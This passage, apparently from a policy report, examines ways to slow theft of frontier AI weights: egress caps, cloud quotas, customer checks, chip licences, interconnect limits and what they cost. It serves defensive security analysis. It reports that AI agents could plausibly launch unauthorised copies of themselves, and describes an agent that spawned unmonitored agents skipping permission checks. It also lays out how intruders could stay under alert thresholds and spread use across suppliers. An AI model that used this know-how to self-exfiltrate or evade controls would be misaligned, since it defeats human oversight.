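The intruder may also be an AI system. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected the agents to become better at this within months.

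In 2026, people used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without permission. A contractor's employee gained access and shared it with colleagues, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention. A limit on computing power would probably not have stopped them, because such light use needs very little of it.

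### Possible frictions

Most of the measures that could slow access to computing power have some other main purpose.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud quotas | In general use | Preventing sudden spikes in demand |
| Customer checks for large amounts of computing | A US rule for certain foreign customers | Export control |
| Alerts and second approval inside a company | Companies publish little about them | Catching misuse |
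| Renewable chip licences | A published design | Controlling exports and AI training |
| Interconnect limits | Small prototypes | Checking that nobody is training a large model |

Alerts inside the developer's own data centre are the most direct defence against someone misusing the weights there. Each job would have an owner, a purpose and a budget of chips and hours. If someone tried to move more than a set number of chips to a new job, the system would notify the people who had been using those chips, and a second person would have to approve the change.

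Choosing the threshold for an alert is difficult. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an alert for any move of more than 1 percent would let an intruder take 1,000 chips unnoticed, enough to run 50 copies of Kimi K3. An alert at 20 chips would go off constantly, because researchers often start jobs of that size. Redwood Research thinks even ten chips for one hour could matter, since an AI system could use them to take thousands of actions in search of a more lasting foothold.

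An intruder may not need to move any chips. In another of Redwood Research's examples, a model misuses part of a training job that already has approval for 100 chip-hours. To catch this, the developer has to check what the chips are doing as well as who reserved them.

Alerts work better against an intruder who wants to train a model. Distillation inside the data centre could produce a smaller model that is easier to steal, but Greenblatt notes that it would occupy many chips for a long time. He thinks this would be very hard to do unnoticed, and not clearly easier than training a model elsewhere.

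### Cloud quotas

A thief without a data centre would probably rent chips from a cloud company. These companies already limit how much each customer can use. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* explains that Amazon sets default quotas for each account in each region, and that a request above the quota fails. For one family of machines with AI chips, the quota starts at zero and grows as the customer uses the account, according to an answer on Amazon's support forum, *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?*

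Customers can request higher quotas. According to another forum answer, in *in general how receptive is amazon to service quotas increase requests*, small increases go through automatically, while Amazon reviews large ones and may ask what they are for. According to a third, in *quota increase appeal*, a first reply takes 24 to 48 hours and the whole process perhaps a couple of days. In effect, Amazon already combines a cap on computing power with a short waiting period.

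Cloud providers set quotas for their own reasons. Google Cloud gives the example of protecting other customers from unforeseen spikes in usage. Quotas presumably also limit the bill that someone can run up with a stolen credit card. These reasons are not evidence that quotas stop people from running stolen models, and a thief will give a plausible answer to a reviewer who asks about the intended use.

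A thief can also apply for chips before the theft is finished. If copying the weights takes 17 days and getting a quota increase takes two, the thief can wait for both at once, and the quota adds no delay. It would add time only if the increase took longer than the copying, or if the thief lost an account and had to start again.

### Identity checks and holds

A cloud company could verify a new customer's identity before renting out a large cluster. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that the US government require such checks, modelled on the ones banks carry out. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that the seller of a physical chip loses control of it after the sale, while a cloud company can keep checking a customer's identity and withdraw access later.

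A hold would give the company time for these checks. The company might rent a new customer eight chips immediately but wait a week before providing 100, and use that week to confirm that the business exists and that its description of the work makes sense. The hold should also cover sudden increases in how much established customers rent, or a thief could avoid it by using a stolen account.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy of the text collected in March 2025, lists the rule as not enacted.

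A rule that the department released on 16 November 2026 goes further for some customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than a certain amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau and some other countries. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads are counted together. Suppliers are expected to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre cannot provide enough information, suppliers must resolve the problem before going ahead.

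The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough to run 37 copies of Kimi K3. The rule's purpose is export control, but it could make it harder for certain foreign companies to use a stolen model on a large scale. It would not affect a thief who needed only 20 chips.

### Chips with a renewable licence

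Chips could also disable themselves unless a regulator regularly renews their licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes such a system, called offline licensing. A simple version could arrive as an update to the chip's firmware, its built-in software. The paper estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain fairly common security features.

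The length of a chip's licence determines how long the chip can keep running after the regulator decides not to renew the licence. With 30-day licences, a chip that falls into the wrong hands could run for up to 30 more days. One-day licences would stop it sooner, but any fault that kept the regulator from renewing licences for more than a day would also shut down every honest user's chips.

Similar locks already work in ordinary products. CNAS (2024), a US think tank, cites iPhones, which use hardware to block unauthorised apps, and Google's data centres, where hardware helps to verify remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips. These examples make the basic technology credible, but they don't show that a lock would withstand a government with thousands of the chips in its own laboratories.

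Licences would also do little to stop thieves from running stolen weights on rented chips. The cloud company would hold a valid licence, and the chip cannot detect whose model it is running. If the company discovered the theft, it could close the thief's account without needing the licence system. Licences are more useful when the owner of the chips is the problem, which is why the proposals concern smuggled chips and unregulated training.

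### Interconnect limits

An interconnect limit caps how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Unlike an egress cap, it usually applies inside a single data centre. It is meant to make large models hard to train across many groups.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to limit connections between chips. The manufacturer can build chips into a fixed group, or pod, with fast connections inside and very slow ones to the outside. A more flexible version sets an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect, or on the total data rate between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests setting the limit so that large training runs take, for example, 100 times longer.

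Training needs far more communication between groups of chips than answering questions does. In large-scale training, each group works on different text and then shares its proposed changes to the weights with the others. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of changes takes up 1.34 terabytes. If each group sends and receives a set every ten seconds, it needs over 250 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips that only answers questions needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, because it just receives prompts and sends back text.

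Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype with two computers, each containing two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. Training runs used 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, while text answers used about 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at 700 kilobytes a second with one request every two seconds. A busier image service would probably need a higher limit.

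They also tried DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less communication. Each computer trained alone for 500 steps before the two combined their results. This cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected it easily, because the data moved in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

Those bursts were possible only because the run had no hard limit. Without one, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take less than an hour and a half to transfer at 2 gigabytes a second. At 1 megabyte a second, they would take 116 days, and DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. If the DiLoCo run needs about the same computing time, the limit would slow training only about 20-fold, short of the 100-fold target. This is a rough estimate from a small model, but it supports Sarbakysh and Moskvin's view that better distributed training is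 the main threat to the method.

Some other kinds of training may also escape the limit. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, consists mostly of generating answers. Training a LoRA updates few weights and so creates little traffic. A small model can fit inside one group, so an intruder who distilled a stolen model into a small one might never exceed the limit.

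The limit would leave most ordinary use of a model unaffected, including use by an intruder. It would stop someone from running a large model only if the groups of chips were very small. For example, a group of eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could not hold Kimi K3. However, the developer could not run the model there either, and a thief's 400-gigabyte version would still fit.

Loading the model onto the chips is a legitimate task that does exceed the limit. At 1 megabyte a second, loading Kimi K3 onto a group of chips would take 18 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts of faster transfer, or sending the weights through a trusted server that checks them first. Any such exception needs the same care as an approved transfer out of the data centre.

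The prototype is far from a production system. It used only four chips, and its monitoring software ran on the machines it was meant to check, so their owner could easily falsify the results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, has built limiters using separate network processors, which would be harder to tamper with.

### Honest customers and several suppliers

Honest users sometimes need many chips at short notice, for instance when a start-up wins a large customer. Existing quotas already cause complaints. Jamison (2026) writes in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* that the process of getting a quota increased causes critical delays for AI start-ups. In *$300 Free Trial is useless without GPU Quota*, a new Google customer describes waiting over a weekend for permission to use a single chip while a 90-day trial ran down. These individual complaints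 don't show how common the problem is.

A cloud company could delay only requests for more than 100 chips, which would spare most small customers. But a thief could run five copies of Kimi K3 without reaching that threshold. A lower threshold would catch more thieves, but it would also delay many more honest users.

The threshold is even less useful if a thief rents from several companies. Copies of a model don't need to communicate with each other, so a thief could rent 20 chips from each of ten suppliers and look like a small customer to each of them. The new US rule counts data centres together if they share resources or workloads, but separate copies need not share either. To spot the thief, the suppliers would have to compare customer records, and even then a thief who used different names might escape notice.

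Companies with enough money have already found other places to rent computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips rented time on them in neighbouring countries. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Shanghai start-up obtained access to about 2,300 restricted chips in Indonesia, and that the operator bought them only after finding this customer. Many people thought such deals were legal at the time, so they are weak evidence about how well a security check would work against a criminal, but they show how easily customers can move to a supplier with looser rules.

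The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this route, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

Slowing access to cloud computing seems most useful against a thief who wants to run a stolen model at large scale but has no chips. It does much less against someone who needs only a few copies, and nothing against a government with its own data centres. Slowing access to computing power is more promising inside a developer's own buildings, where a thief cannot switch suppliers and one company can track every chip.

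## What do these measures cost legitimate users and researchers?

A customer who only chats with a model would hardly notice an egress cap, since the developer has to set it above the amount of text that customers need. The cap mostly hinders the developer's own engineers, who move whole models between sites, and researchers and auditors who need to look inside a model.

### Who moves weights, and how often?

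Take a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, which makes 2 terabytes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo-DCR*, report that copying a model of this scale between two regions of Amazon's cloud takes 87.5 minutes. Under the cap of 90 gigabytes a day from the earlier examples, it would take:

2,000 / 90 = 22 days

That is more than 360 times as long. A backup of a half-trained model would take even longer, because training software usually keeps a more precise version of each weight, plus two running averages used to calculate the next adjustment. At 4 bytes each, these three numbers per weight total 12 terabytes for the whole model.

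| Task | How often | Data leaving the site | Time at 90 GB a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy to another data centre or cloud company | Once per site for each version | 2 TB | 22 days |
| Off-site backup of a model in training | Depends on how much work the developer can afford to lose | 12 TB | 133 days |
| Full refresh during reinforcement learning | Every training step | 2 TB | 22 days |
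| Refresh with only the changed weights | Every training step | About 5 GB | 80 minutes |

Copying weights to other sites is the easiest use to fit around a waiting period, because a developer can request the copies early. If a developer sends a new version to ten sites every month and requests all ten copies together, a 48-hour waiting period delays each release only once. The developer can also withdraw a faulty version without a transfer if each site keeps the previous one.

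Anthropic requires cloud companies that sell its models to match its own controls, including access approval, audit logs, penetration tests and code review by several people. Smaller cloud companies may not be able to afford these controls.

The developer can move backups off-site on encrypted disks, but each trip takes staff time, so it will probably make fewer trips. If it sends a disk once a week and a fire destroys the site, it could lose seven days of training. On 100,000 chips, at an assumed $2 an hour each, that is about $34 million of computing.

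Ordinary hardware failures are too frequent for a person to approve each recovery. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so a chip fails about every 26 seconds. Recovery has to be automatic, so a waiting period can apply only to data that leaves the site. In Google's system, a group of chips that has been offline for a long time gets an up-to-date copy of the model from another group. If the two groups are in different cities, recovery sends the whole model off-site.

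### Refreshing the model during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, one group of chips generates attempts at tasks and another adjusts the weights. Generating the attempts takes over 70 percent of the time, according to Jiang and colleagues. It also suits different hardware, so developers often run it on separate clusters, sometimes in other regions. After each adjustment, the first group must receive the new weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run across several locations in which sending a 62-gigabyte model took an average of 14 minutes.

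Engineers have found a way to send much less data by sending only the weights that have changed. The 16-bit format that these systems commonly use stores only two or three significant digits, so a stored weight changes only if the adjustment is larger than about 1/256 of its value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical adjustment is 0.000003, so the stored weight stays the same until about 26 adjustments in the same direction have built up. Jiang and colleagues measured six models and found that only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the weights changed at each step.

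The training cluster can therefore send just the changed weights and their positions. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) projects that this would cut each refresh of a model with 671 billion parameters from 1,342 gigabytes to 31, before further compression. The makers of the coding tool Cursor have already used this method commercially, to train a model with a trillion parameters. Their *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of each update as "a handful of gigabytes". They uploaded an update to shared cloud storage at every step, and clusters in the United States and Europe used it to rebuild the model.

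Even these small updates would be slow to send under a tight cap. At 5 gigabytes each, only 18 could leave per day, so the 500 steps that Hu and colleagues ran in one of their tests would take at least 28 days. The updates would also total 2.5 terabytes, more than the model itself, so a cap that allowed the whole run would also let a thief take a complete copy in the same period. If the thief could shrink the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, the copy would be only as large as 29 updates.

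### Training across distant sites

The largest training runs no longer fit in one building. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) write in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in a single building, but Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. About 11 percent of the traffic passed between buildings. They expect the next models to need sites in different regions, because no single location can get enough electricity.

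Microsoft has also linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to work as one system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. A Microsoft executive quoted in *Multicluster training* puts the capacity of the company's network between AI sites at up to 400 terabits, presumably per second. A cap of 90 gigabytes a day allows an average of about 8 megabits per second, one 48-millionth of that capacity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

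The draft SL5 standard conflicts directly with this trend. Thiergart and colleagues require each weight enclave to stay within one facility and forbid direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers between sites have to go on disks. They acknowledge that these rules may make training across distant sites impossible, or may require very different methods. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange results by courier once a day.

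The draft lists this among its open questions because the rule depends on whether anyone can secure a long-distance cable against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices from different makers connected in series. If someone can, the draft could allow fast connections between enclaves. It requests evidence on this, and ideas for how to train with disks if no one can.

A courier could easily carry the data, since 2 terabytes fit on one disk. The difficulty is that each site would have to train alone for a long time. Sites usually combine their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. By the same reasoning, it would take about 36,000 years under the cap of 90 gigabytes a day.

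With DiLoCo and similar methods, sites exchange results less often. Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one at each step, so the sites exchange the equivalent of the whole model every 24 steps. This takes about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters did as well on tests as conventionally trained ones. The method also handles chip failures better. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system. Google DeepMind (2026) has also used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

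These connections are slow for AI training but fast for a thief. A model with 12 billion parameters takes up 24 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a complete copy could leave in 38 to 96 seconds. Low-communication training has this weakness because the sites exchange roughly a model's worth of data each time they combine their results. If the cap is just high enough for these exchanges, then:

time to steal = time between exchanges × (size of stolen copy / size of one exchange)

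If each exchange between sites is as large as a copy of the model's weights, a cap that allows one exchange a day also allows a thief to take the weights in a day. Smaller exchanges allow a lower cap, which slows theft. Miahi and Belilovsky reduced each exchange from 30.5 gigabytes to 1.77 in reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter model. If the cap allowed one exchange of that size a day, stealing a 14-gigabyte copy of the model would take about eight days, but a thief who compressed the copy eightfold would need only one.

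Low-communication training is therefore more useful for making couriers practical than for making a network cap practical. But if a step takes ten seconds, a site relying on daily courier deliveries would train alone for 8,640 steps at a time, 360 times as long as in Google's experiments. Those experiments don't show whether the model would still learn well with such long gaps between deliveries.

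### Researchers and auditors

Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour, produces far more data than ordinary use. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each passing on 7,000 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes per number, one token produces 840 kilobytes of internal data, compared with 2 bytes for the token itself. Recording this data for a million tokens, roughly ten short books, would produce 840 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to send out under the example cap.

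Thiergart and colleagues place interpretability work inside the weight enclave, so researchers can analyse the data where it is. But they ban interactive coding there, and researchers must have every program tested and signed before it runs. This could slow interpretability research more than the cap does, because researchers often try an idea, look at the result and change a few lines. If approval takes a day, ten variations that used to take an afternoon would take two working weeks. Researchers could avoid many of these delays by developing the program on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, though some findings about a small model will not carry over to a large one.

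A developer worried about theft may also limit outside auditors to sending the model questions and reading its answers. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue in an Alignment Forum opinion piece that this is too little access for a good audit, because question-and-answer tests are shallow and can miss biases or inputs that make a model misbehave. Interpretability work also usually needs gradients, which measure how the output would change if the model's internal numbers changed slightly.

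Volkov and colleagues propose having auditors work on the model in secure rooms like those governments already use for secret documents. Visitors to these rooms hand over their phones and belongings, the walls block sound and radio signals, and guards watch the door. Inside, auditors could work on the model freely but could not take paper or storage devices out. They suggest building the rooms in universities and in cities with many AI companies, or using ones that already exist. They think this could also give academics access to models they would otherwise never see.

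A milder version gives auditors a laptop with no USB ports or printer access that connects only to the developer's research system. The auditor can read the screen and type, but copying large files is much harder. The screen images still reach the laptop over a network, so that connection needs a data cap as well.

Volkov and colleagues do not know how much a secure room would slow auditors down. They say it might reduce productivity by 20 percent, by a factor of two or by a factor of ten. Whether the idea works depends on the size of the slowdown. A four-week audit would take five weeks with a 20 percent loss, eight weeks at half speed, and 40 weeks at a tenth of the speed, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

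### How exceptions undo a limit

People often ask for exceptions to controls that get in their way. These exceptions tend to outlast the reasons for them, and a thief needs only one. Suppose a site caps data transfers at 90 gigabytes a day but allows engineers another 900 for a training project. A thief who can use both routes could copy Kimi K3 in 1.6 days instead of 17. If nobody closes the extra route when the project ends, the developer may still believe that copying the model would take 17 days.

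Staff can also create risks without any formal exception. An engineer who has to wait two days for every transfer may keep a spare copy of the weights on a machine outside the protected network, where the cap does not apply. Others may ask for more access than they need to avoid asking again. Anthropic's temporary permissions help with this second problem because they expire automatically.

Outsiders can't easily judge how common such workarounds are at AI companies. In May 2025, Anthropic was still planning to better measure whether staff resolve exceptions on time. A company that has just begun to limit outgoing data will probably have many exceptions, because it is still learning what data each system needs to send.

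The leaks from Mistral and Meta involved copies that the developers had shared on purpose. Volkov and colleagues cite reports that Mistral gave a full model to a few other companies, and that an employee of one of them leaked it. Meta planned to release LLaMA gradually to researchers and partners, but it appeared on a public forum a week after the announcement. An egress cap at Mistral or Meta would not have prevented either leak, because a cap does little to protect a copy that has already left by an approved route. These cases don't show that friction drives people to share weights carelessly.

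Frequent requests also encourage reviewers to approve out of habit. To reduce the burden of reviewing changes to its code, Anthropic has its model Claude help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which should leave people more time for the important ones. Using an AI reviewer for transfers of weights would be riskier, since a thief who found a request that it accepted could use that request again.

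### Reducing the cost

Moving work inside the boundary removes many of the transfers. If the chips that generate attempts in reinforcement learning are in the same enclave as the chips that train the model, the updates don't cross the boundary and the cap doesn't apply to them. Another site could generate the attempts only if it also held the weights. The developer therefore gives up using spare chips at other sites, which can slow training. In one of Google's experiments with a small model, using up to four times as many chips whenever extra ones were available cut training time by 38 percent.

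A pre-approved route suits transfers that are large but predictable. Reviewers could approve a whole training run once, with a fixed destination, a total allowance and an end date, instead of approving each of 500 updates. In the earlier example, the allowance might be 3 terabytes, which is enough for a full copy of the weights, so the protection comes from the fixed destination. A thief who controlled the sending site could only send the weights to another enclave, which would have its own low cap on data going to the outside world. This works only if the thief can't also read the data in transit, which Thiergart and colleagues leave as an open question.

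Developers can also set longer delays for more sensitive models. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, but found that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did not come close to the level that would call for them. It said it might remove the protections if it found a model did not need them. Similarly, a company could delay transfers of its newest model's weights for 48 hours but allow immediate transfers of an old model's weights if free models had already caught up with it. The company would have to keep its sensitivity ratings up to date, and lowering a rating should take as long as any other change to the waiting period, so that a thief could not avoid the delay by relabelling the model.

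### Will developers under competitive pressure accept the cost?

AI companies work hard to save minutes when moving model weights, so they will not readily wait a day for a courier, particularly if their rivals don't have to. Meta and Microsoft are spending heavily on faster connections between sites, while a strict cap would require much slower ones. Speed also matters within a single training run. Jiang and colleagues estimate that sending only the changed weights would make each step of reinforcement learning 1.4 to 1.5 times faster for a model with a trillion parameters.

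Anthropic's experience supports the view that AI developers will accept substantial security measures. It added more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them, and 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles. It reported that its new rules for code changes did not significantly slow its engineers. It also expects that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and regards its limits on outbound data as preparation for that. However, it described these limits as preliminary, and a loose limit interferes little with normal work. We therefore can't infer whether Anthropic would accept a limit strict enough to rule out training across several sites.

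The incentives may change as AI systems do more of the research. If a company's best models work mainly on its own research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, a theft would do it more harm, and a tight cap on text would hinder it less. But the company would still want to train its next model on as many chips as it could power, so the conflict over distant sites would remain.

Developers will probably accept limits on chatbot traffic and short waits for planned copies long before they agree to train in one place. The SL5 Task Force has designed its plan around this reluctance. Companies would prepare the buildings and hardware by 2028 or 2029, so that they could move to the highest security level within six months of deciding to. This postpones most of the daily inconvenience, but not the cost of construction. Free models catch up with the best closed ones in four to ten months, so a company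 that waited until it had a dangerous model before making the change could leave that model less protected for most of the period when it was most worth stealing.

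## Who uses these measures, and which threats do they leave open?

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, but outsiders can't tell how much protection this gives. When it introduced the limits in May 2025, Anthropic called them experimental, unlike many of its other new controls, which it described as established good practice. It also promised to keep improving the limits and its defences against sophisticated insiders.

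### What Anthropic discloses

By February 2026 Anthropic no longer called the limits preliminary. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists them first among ten notable controls and says they are meant to make theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. This is weaker than the 2025 goal of making it very difficult for a thief to finish before anyone noticed.

Several of the other nine controls work better when a transfer is slow. For example, people with privileged access to Anthropic's cloud systems have to log in again every hour. A thief who depended on this login to copy weights for 17 days would have to renew it about 400 times, while a theft that took less than an hour might not need a renewal. Another control blocks attempts to write weights to cloud storage outside the protected systems, which prevents one way of avoiding the limit.

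Decoys also work well when transfers are slow. Anthropic (2026) says its October 2024 security plans included fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. A thief who copied the fake weights under a tight transfer limit would alert the defenders and lose weeks of work. By May 2025 the company was using some kind of decoy, but it did not say whether that included fake weights.

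The most important facts about the limits are missing from what Anthropic published up to February 2026.

| Question | Anthropic's public answer |
| --- | --- |
| Does it limit outgoing data? | Yes, since May 2025 |
| How much can leave in a day? | Not given |
| Does hardware enforce the limit? | It calls the limits "network-level restrictions", without details |
| Has anyone tested the limit? | It runs simulated attacks on its systems, but gives no results for the limit |
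| How many exceptions are there? | Not given, though it was working to reduce them in May 2025 |

Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, again lists ten controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company removed caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which. Readers therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness.

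Some of this secrecy is justified, because a thief who knows what level of traffic sets off an alarm can stay just below it. But a hardware limit still works when the thief knows about it, so a developer could publish a guaranteed minimum time, such as "nobody could copy this model over our network in less than 30 days", and let an outside auditor check it.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports. It did not request one for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

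### Plans for isolated networks

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It has since built prototype environments and run its usual work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose, but the roadmap does not give the result. The plan may be easier to carry out because it covers only inference, which needs far less communication between sites than training does.

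Anthropic has also built a prototype of inference verification that runs on its real traffic and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, it began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one rare, harmless fault. *Previous goals* (2026) gives the purpose as catching attackers who secretly modify a model. Catching a thief who hides weights in the model's answers is a different task. Signatures alone would not catch the thief, because a compromised server could presumably sign an answer containing stolen data. Re-running the answers could catch the thief, but Anthropic has not published the error rates that would show how much data could still be hidden.

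The August report also describes Anthropic's "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so no customers use it and a much lower cap might suit it.

### Other developers and the two standards

The draft SL5 standard is indirect evidence that other developers are interested in these limits. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, four Anthropic employees, and former heads of security at Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Their list, which was unfinished at publication, includes nobody from Meta or xAI. People who have held senior security jobs therefore helped shape a standard that includes hardware limits on outgoing data, but their companies may not have installed such limits, and the contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

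Developers can choose whether to follow this draft or RAND's newer framework for SL3.

| | RAND's SL3 framework | SL5 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 25 August 2026 | March 2026, as version 0.1 |
| Attackers it should stop | Organised criminals and insiders | The most capable states |
| Time needed | Six to 12 months | Preparation until 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch over |

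RAND chose its SL3 controls to address 31 kinds of attack that it considers highly feasible. A developer that started on the day of publication would finish putting them in place between late February and late August 2027. Anthropic has a similar deadline of 1 July 2027 for most of the items on its list of security improvements, but its public roadmap does not link that list to RAND's framework.

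The SL5 draft is much further from completion. Its first version covers only what a company has to start years in advance, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features. Thiergart and colleagues leave most ordinary controls for later versions. A company that waited for the final text before ordering hardware could easily miss the 2028 or 2029 target.

### The contractor incident of 2026

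Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They then used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, this route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. An outside tip alerted Anthropic in April, and it stopped the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors got no weights or customer data. This is probably the unauthorised access to Mythos that Fortune (2026) covered in April.

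Anthropic took ninety minutes to respond, but two weeks to detect that the contractors could reach Mythos Preview. In those two weeks, a thief copying Kimi K3 under a cap of 90 gigabytes a day would have had 1,260 gigabytes, or 81 percent of the file. If they had first compressed the weights to 400 gigabytes, they would have finished on the fifth day.

This comparison may be too harsh, because the contractors worked through a vendor's systems, and Anthropic presumably watches the servers that hold its weights more closely. On the other hand, several people knew about the stolen key, so an outsider could hear about it and warn the company, whereas a spy who copies weights has no reason to tell anyone.

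The August report also describes a much longer failure on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons. The roughly 50,000 people with access had 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting also switched off the record of anything the filters would have flagged, so nobody noticed. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely.

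An egress cap without separate byte counters could fail in the same way if one setting both exempted a connection from the cap and turned off the alarm for that connection.

In another case that ai.rud.is describes, an AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources started more agents that skipped the usual permission checks. None of this activity was monitored. People found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, and copying weights leaves no such clue.

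### Distillation

A customer can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In the August report, a distillation attack counts as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them makes another model measurably better at high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology.

An egress cap can't prevent this. Ten thousand transcripts of 50,000 tokens each take up about 1 gigabyte, which a cap of 90 gigabytes a day would let through in 16 minutes. A cap low enough to stop the attacker would cut off honest customers first.

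In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) says that other developers already distil Anthropic's models. Thezvi worried most that the contractors might have used their stolen key for distillation, though there is no public evidence that they did.

Anthropic's main defence is to hide the text that would teach another model the most. It gives customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. When an AI agent writes a passage of 50 to 500 tokens between the steps of a task, a smaller model now replaces it with a shorter paraphrase. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time of the report, the paraphrasing applied only to the model Fable 5, and Anthropic did not yet consider the defences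 very robust against someone trying to get around them.

Limits on individual accounts can slow distillation more than an egress cap can. If each account could receive only 20 long transcripts a day, one account would need 500 days to collect 10,000. But an attacker with 500 accounts could collect them in a day, so the limit depends on how well the provider checks who opens accounts. Anthropic also intervenes when it suspects distillation. A June statement quoted by Willison (2026) implies that customers can see when this happens. That helps honest customers complain, but attackers also learn when to change accounts.

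The best argument for protecting weights, even though attackers can distil a model, is that a distilled model only imitates the original. The attacker has to pay to train it, and it may lack abilities that its training transcripts do not cover, whereas a thief who takes the weights has the original model. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as distillation becomes harder, which is one reason Anthropic expects weight security to get more difficult.

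### Training methods and adapters

Slowing the network does not protect secrets that fit in a short document. For example, Fortune was the first to report that the Mythos model existed, after a security lapse left details about it in a database that anyone could read.

Developers can protect such secrets better by restricting who sees them. Anthropic's 2024 plans included separate permissions for each role, covering training techniques among other things. The SL5 draft goes further and places research code on a network with no outside connections, although it keeps the strictest rules for the enclaves that hold the weights. A thief who learns a training method still needs the chips, the money and probably some months to train a model with it. This gives the developer some time, but the developer cannot control how much.

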